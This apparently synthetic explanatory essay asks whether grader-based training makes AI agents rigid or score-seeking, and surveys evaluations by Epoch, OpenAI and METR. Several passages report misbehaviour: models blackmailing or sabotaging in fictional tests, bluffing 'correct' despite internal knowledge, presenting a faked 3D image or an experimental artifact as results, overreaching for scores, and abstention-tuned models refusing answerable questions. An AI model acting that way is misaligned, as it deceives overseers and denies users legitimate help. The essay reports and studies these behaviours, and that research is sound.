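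The reward penalizes needless questions only lightly. In a task with four blockers, a relevant question adds 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end, while an irrelevant one subtracts 0.1. A question with probability *p* of being relevant is therefore worth asking if 0.55*p* is more than 0.1 × (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 15%. A company whose staff had to answer the questions would probably want a higher threshold, and could set one by increasing the penalty.

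### Choosing between two actions

Judgment also includes seeing that one action is better than another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained this skill separately in *Agentic Critical Training*. At each step of a recorded expert path, they sampled an action from the untrained model. If it differed from the expert's, they showed the model both actions in random order and asked which was better. They trained the model by RL, with a reward of 1 for choosing the expert's action. In environments with a list of valid actions, the model earned 0.1 for choosing any other action on the list.

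The model then learned to produce the expert's actions by SFT. The final agent was never given pairs of actions. The researchers compared this with Early Experience, which also uses an expert action and an alternative, but trains the model by SFT to reproduce a written explanation of why the expert's action is better. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without later RL.

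| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on expert actions | 85.7 | 79.9 | 28.0 | 21.9 |
| The same SFT for twice as long | 84.8 | 79.1 | 31.4 | 22.0 |
| SFT on actions and fixed explanations | 86.4 | 79.1 | 30.9 | 22.8 |
| Choosing by RL, then SFT | 89.8 | 83.6 | 32.0 | 32.9 |

Practice at choosing helped most in the science laboratory, where it added about 11 points and longer SFT added almost nothing. The difference in the online store was too small to mean much. In another comparison, where all the agents received ordinary RL at the end, teaching the choices by SFT instead of RL gave slightly better results in new household rooms but worse results in the store and the laboratory.

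The trained model was also harder to mislead. The researchers gave the model 400 new pairs of household actions, each with a plausible but false argument for the wrong one. The original model still chose the expert's action 2% of the time, and the trained model 51%. In one household task, an agent trained only by SFT repeated a failed action until time ran out, while an agent trained by the full method worked out the cause and corrected itself. The researchers selected this example, so it doesn't show how often either outcome occurs.

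This training still treats one recorded action as correct, even if the alternative would work just as well. The method relies on the untrained model's suggestions usually being worse than the recorded action. That assumption is reasonable for small models in these environments, but less so for a capable support agent. The gains therefore came from practice in comparing actions, not from a grader that accepts more of them.

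### Reasons compared with correct behavior

Early Experience shows that copying explanations doesn't always help much, yet explanations are central to how Anthropic trains its models. *Claude's new constitution*, which the company published in January 2026, introduces a document that describes how Claude should behave and why, whereas an earlier version listed standalone principles. Anthropic argues that rules can't anticipate every situation and that a model may apply them rigidly where they no longer serve their purpose. It also argues that a model that understands the purpose is more likely to act well in a new case.

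The company also keeps some firm rules for high-stakes matters, because they make behavior more predictable and easier to test. It asks Claude generally to put human oversight ahead of its other aims, since current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. An agent's judgment is least useful as a safeguard when it may itself be flawed. A shop could likewise explain why it checks customers' identities and still require the agent to do so before every refund.

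In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested the value of teaching a model reasons. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of the tests. SFT on about 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in similar situations lowered this only to 15%.

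The researchers then generated new responses with instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its ethics and values, and removed those instructions before training. The model behaved well in these examples too, but was more likely to explain why. Training on the best set lowered the rate to about 3%.

Training on another set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, produced the same improvement as training on a set of test-like situations 28 times as large. The resulting model also did better on a broader safety assessment. Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution before it was used for training, which lowered the rate of misbehavior from 19% to about 1%.

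These are some of the most direct comparisons between training on reasons and training on correct behavior alone. But they don't isolate the effect of the explanations, because rewriting a response can improve more than the reasons it gives. They also concern temptation, and an agent's refusal to blackmail someone may not predict whether it will stop calling a broken tool repeatedly.

Other results on teaching principles are mixed. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes experiments in which models trained on documents explaining the values behind rules generalized better than models trained on lists of rules. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found weaker effects. It trained models on documents about a charter with seven clauses, then on examples that involved only five. The documents raised compliance with the other two clauses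 from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The principles carried over to situations without examples, but not reliably enough to replace the examples.

### Whether reward can teach judgment

Adding unsolvable problems to RL reversed most of the damage in three of Shi and colleagues' four models, which suggests that reward can teach a model when to ask or stop. There is also evidence that models often have the necessary knowledge and don't use it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have an internal sense of whether a problem is solvable, even when they answer it anyway.

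*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows how a reward can create this gap. In one of its tasks, a model decides whether a short program is correct. If the model reports a bug, it must give an input on which the program fails, and it receives a reward *r* if a checker confirms the failure. No test can prove that a program is correct, so the model receives a reward *b* whenever it answers "correct", even if the program has a bug.

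On a buggy program, a model whose reports succeed with probability *p* gets an average reward of *pr* for reporting the bug, where *r* is the reward for a successful report, and *b* for bluffing. One model started with *p* = 0.735, so if *r* is 1 and *b* is 0.9, it gets more reward on average by bluffing. In seven sets of experiments, no run that began with *pr* greater than *b* ended with the model bluffing almost all the time, while many that began with *pr* less than *b* did. After one such collapse, on a logic task, a simple classifier could still read the right answer from the model's internal activity, even though the model had stopped reporting it.

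Too large a reward for a bug report caused the opposite error. When *pr* was three times *b*, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. The reward for "I don't know" needs the same balance. If it is always 0.8 and the reward for a correct answer is 1, a model that is right 70% of the time gets more reward by never answering. To learn judgment instead of a general preference, the model has to see cases of both kinds and get more reward for telling them apart.

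Existing methods often fall short of this. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests whether models decline questions they can't answer from either their own knowledge or the documents supplied. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to abstain answered 24.5% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 57.9% for its baseline, mostly because it refused questions that other models got right. The benchmark also includes the 3-billion-parameter model from *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026), which was trained with RL to abstain and name the missing information. It abstained correctly 87.7% of the time and attempted 73.1% of questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained correctly at the same rate but attempted 78.7%. *DeclineCraft* concludes that such fine-tuning makes models more cautious without making them better at telling when caution is necessary.

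Trinh and colleagues' agents became more discerning, finding more of the gaps and asking fewer unnecessary questions. Together with Shi and colleagues' experiment, this suggests that missing rewards explain poor judgment about when to ask or stop better than an inability to learn from reward does. The evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, tested mostly on tasks that resembled their training. It also may not extend to other kinds of judgment. In the Beijing sandbox, training an agent to refuse impossible tasks did little to help it recover when another method was available, so each ability may need to be practiced and rewarded separately.

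## Evidence from open-ended work

Most of the training experiments so far used small models and tasks with a known solution. Companies give much stronger models work that has no reference path, such as designing an experiment or drawing a chart for publication, and people judge the results. If narrow training makes agents rigid, some of the damage should appear in this work, even in models with excellent benchmark scores.

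### Eleven tasks from a research group

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested models on the work of its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the version of this test that Epoch ran in October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research project planning. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

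The graders used the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 100% on a task would mean that Epoch could hand that task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, at 65%.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports the results for newer models in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as Epoch would expect from a contractor. In hand grading, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

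The index had been a better guide for the earlier pair. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164, and the two also did equally well on Epoch's tasks. Rankings also depend on the choice of tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, despite its weakness in software engineering. So two models with similar benchmark scores can differ a lot at one organization's work, but the 17-point gap doesn't prove that Fable 5.2 has better judgment in general.

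In October, the leading models did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment. This could be because models learn mostly what programs can grade. A simpler possible explanation is that open-ended work is harder to do from written background alone, without a colleague's comments on a draft.

### Whether Epoch's failures were rigid

In one of the October failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and unexpectedly got no answer from 22% of the runs, because it had set the limit on their output too low. A careful researcher would have suspected the limit, raised it and run the experiment again. Astra instead presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

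The environment gave Astra no signal that the plan had gone wrong, just as the support agent gets no error message when a colleague has already refunded the kettle. Astra still noticed that answers were missing, but it misunderstood why. A lack of skill at interpreting experiments explains that mistake at least as well as a memorized routine does.

Fable 5.1's trouble with a chart looks even less like rigidity. The model had many examples of Epoch's style, yet it put so much information in the chart that the point was lost. An agent that copied too closely would probably have made a plainer chart, more like the examples.

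The November results are more relevant. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. If an agent's training attempts ended as soon as it reached an accepted result, it would have had little practice improving a draft that already passed. But a model could also learn to settle for a first attempt from a penalty for length, and it could learn to repeat familiar ideas from pretraining, as the altered riddles suggest.

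The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This suggests that more revision wouldn't have helped much, since an agent has to recognize a better version to choose it. This is a failure of judgment in the ordinary sense, but it concerns how the model evaluates work, and a model could have the same problem even if it had dozens of methods to choose from.

Some of these weaknesses are temporary. In an earlier trial by Epoch's Anson Ho, AI failed every task. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch removed that task from the test and partly automated the work.

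### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish the company's own research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. OpenAI sorted the tasks in the first two rows by how long they would take a person.

| Work | Period | Finished without human intervention |
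|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four hours | March → October | 23% → 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight hours | March → October | 13% → 35% |
| Watching training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | August 1 to October 18 | 25% |

In the last two rows, agents didn't do better where a program can check the result. They usually failed at writing the code for running a model, though a program can test whether that code gives the right output and how fast it runs. They usually succeeded at watching a training run for trouble, which a rigid agent should do badly. Perhaps most of that trouble takes familiar forms, such as a crash or a sudden jump in the error rate. The published rates don't separate familiar problems from new ones, or adjust for how hard the two kinds of work are.

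Success without intervention is also an imperfect measure of judgment. An agent that asked a researcher which of two datasets to use would presumably count as needing help, even if asking was the right thing to do, while one that guessed correctly would count as a success. The failures in the table may therefore include some good decisions.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Software allows a more direct comparison, because the same work can be tested automatically and reviewed by a person. METR (2026) had four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 code changes written by AI. The changes addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of them and failed 31. The reviewers decided whether they would accept each change into the project, without knowing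 whether a person or a model had written it.

People can be inconsistent about such decisions, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 68%, so a 34% approval rate would become 50%. This adjustment reduced the average gap between the models' test scores and approval rates from 35 points to 24. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for their inconsistency.

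The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change:

- It didn't fix the reported problem or had bugs of its own.
- It broke other code.
- It was poorly written or ignored the project's conventions.

The kinds of failure changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its code didn't do what it was supposed to. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would once have failed the tests now passed and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was noticeably weaker than the Claude models.

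These tests accepted too much, which is the opposite of the single-path problem. METR also looked for valid changes that the tests had rejected, and found them in only one of the 27 issues where maintainers reviewed a failed attempt. OpenAI found overly strict tests far more often, but it had chosen to audit problems that a strong model kept failing. An agent trained on tests like those in METR's sample would rarely lose credit for using another method. The main problem would be that it didn't learn what maintainers want beyond working code.

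METR doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. The agents had one try and no feedback, whereas a human programmer normally revises a change after review. METR also expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and the models are at least a year old. Approval showed some sign of rising more slowly than test scores, by about 10 points a year, but this mostly disappeared when METR included only models that were the best available when they were released.

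In 2025, METR made a smaller comparison of 18 tasks and one model, with its own staff as reviewers. The human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 sample. The later comparison is more reliable, but a 17-line repair leaves few choices about how to organize the work, so the comparison is weaker evidence about long, open-ended projects. Both comparisons were based on the finished code, which doesn't show whether the agent kept repeating a failed step along the way.

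### A web page parser and open problems

The best evidence against general rigidity is that agents now finish long projects and solve previously unsolved problems. The 2-billion-parameter agent that Wu and colleagues trained failed most tasks in OSWorld. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that this much larger model scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Findings from small agents may not hold for large ones.

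The programmer Simon Willison describes a project in which a program could check almost completely whether the goal had been met. Emil Stenström used coding agents to build JustHTML, a *parser* that turns the text of a web page into a structured tree of headings, paragraphs and links. The agents tested their code against an extensive public test suite. Willison then had GPT-5.2 translate the whole parser from Python into JavaScript, which took four and a half hours.

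The HTML standard defines the correct parse tree even for a badly written page, so each test can have one right answer, and the programmer can write any code that produces it. When a change fixes one test and breaks six others, the agent has to find out why, and its next step depends on which tests failed, so an agent that could only replay a fixed sequence of steps would get stuck early.

The tests don't measure whether the code is easy to read or pleasant for other programmers to use, the kind of quality that METR's maintainers often found lacking. GPT-5.2 also had a finished Python version to follow, and it may have seen similar code in pretraining because other parsers are publicly available. The project is good evidence that an agent can persist and correct mistakes, but weaker evidence that it can decide what to build.

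Open problems in mathematics and physics are even more open-ended, because they have no recorded solution. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports on an AI proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. A proof checker accepts any valid chain of steps, however unusual, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement captures the question physicists were asking. Physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version, while the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased.

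Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that the model also built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's last theorem in 30 hours. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the model had an outline to follow for that proof.

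The new proofs rule out the strong claim that models trained with automatic graders can only repeat procedures. They don't rule out the narrower claim that a model able to find an original proof might still act rigidly in other work, such as by calling a broken refund tool ten times. This might happen because a model working on a proof can abandon hundreds of failed approaches without harming anyone and use a checker to confirm when it has succeeded, while a support agent often has one chance and no checker.

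There is less evidence from work with no checker. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Fable 5.2 to make the most impressive thing it could for readers of a newsletter, with no further feedback. Mollick saw creativity and judgment in the video it made and rated it at about the level of a human expert, but also found that the model still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. This is one person's opinion of one piece of work, but the request left nearly every decision to the model, so a fixed procedure would have helped little.

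### Seeking the score

The same training might instead teach an agent to look for anything that will score, which would produce nearly the opposite behavior. The agent would readily switch methods and improvise when blocked, but it would neglect whatever the grader doesn't check.

Suppose the refund tool breaks and the agent tells the customer that the $40 is on its way. Under the first account, the agent is following its usual sequence of refund, then confirmation. Under the second, it is producing the message that graders have rewarded. To tell these apart, a researcher could state in the prompt that the grader will check whether the payment was made. An agent that seeks the score should then switch to the returns tool, while a rigid one should send the same false confirmation.

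The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes work that fits the score-seeking account. GPT-5.5 delivered a faked 3D image, which a reviewer could catch only by opening the project and inspecting its shapes. An AI judge that can't operate the software reliably would miss it. METR's results fit too, since the code passed the tests but ignored the project's conventions, as one would expect from an agent that had learned to satisfy tests. But neither case shows what the agent was aiming at. GPT-5.5 may have been unable to build the object, and the coding agents may not have known the conventions.

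Some incidents in 2026 also involved agents that overreached while pursuing a task or a score. Those agents evidently weren't limited to a memorized sequence, so their behavior is a reason not to treat flexibility as good in itself.

The planted answers are harder to explain on this account. An agent looking for any way to score should have used a file containing the solution, yet gpt-oss-120b rarely used the one in SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.5's flight upgrades don't fit well either, because the model kept finding a workaround that the grader marked as a failure. It seems to have been trying to get the customer a new flight date.

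The two accounts can also describe different stages of the same process. Kabra and colleagues' search agent learned to paste in whole questions in pursuit of the score during training, and the habit was rigid afterward. A more capable model might learn the broader rule of working out what the grader rewards, and it would look flexible in the same test. The training score doesn't determine which rule a model learns, so this is another case of underspecification.

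### Why records of real work can't identify the cause

A company's records rarely show which part of an agent's training caused a failure. Developers of leading models don't usually publish how many of their training tasks accept only one path, how they grade the rest, or how much they train on each kind. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's progress to research on pretraining, RL and alignment together. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra probably differ in all three, so the 17-point gap on Epoch's tasks can't be traced to a difference in graders.

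Uneven ability across tasks may also be enough to explain the failures, without a narrow grader. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes models that perform like experts on many difficult tasks and fail at others that most people find simple. A model could be poor at designing charts because it had little good practice with them. Training on more charts would then help, but a more permissive grader for its coding tasks wouldn't.

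The work also changes along with the models. OpenAI used an updated method to compare March with October and warned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. If researchers stop assigning jobs on which agents get stuck, the success rate rises even if no agent has become more flexible, and harder assignments can lower the rate even as agents improve. The software around the models changes too. The median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose by 62% between September and October, and OpenAI lists more expensive models and new harnesses among the possible reasons.

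An experiment can remove some of these differences. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The shared task and random assignment make this gap much easier to attribute to the models than a change in OpenAI's success rates. But the trial measures the combined effect of everything the developer changed between the two models, so it can't show whether the graders used in training contributed to the gap.

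The same design would work for the two-copy comparison described earlier if reviewers had the full record of each attempt as well as the finished work. Outside researchers can run that comparison on small open models, but only the developers of the leading models have the checkpoints and training data needed to run it on those models.
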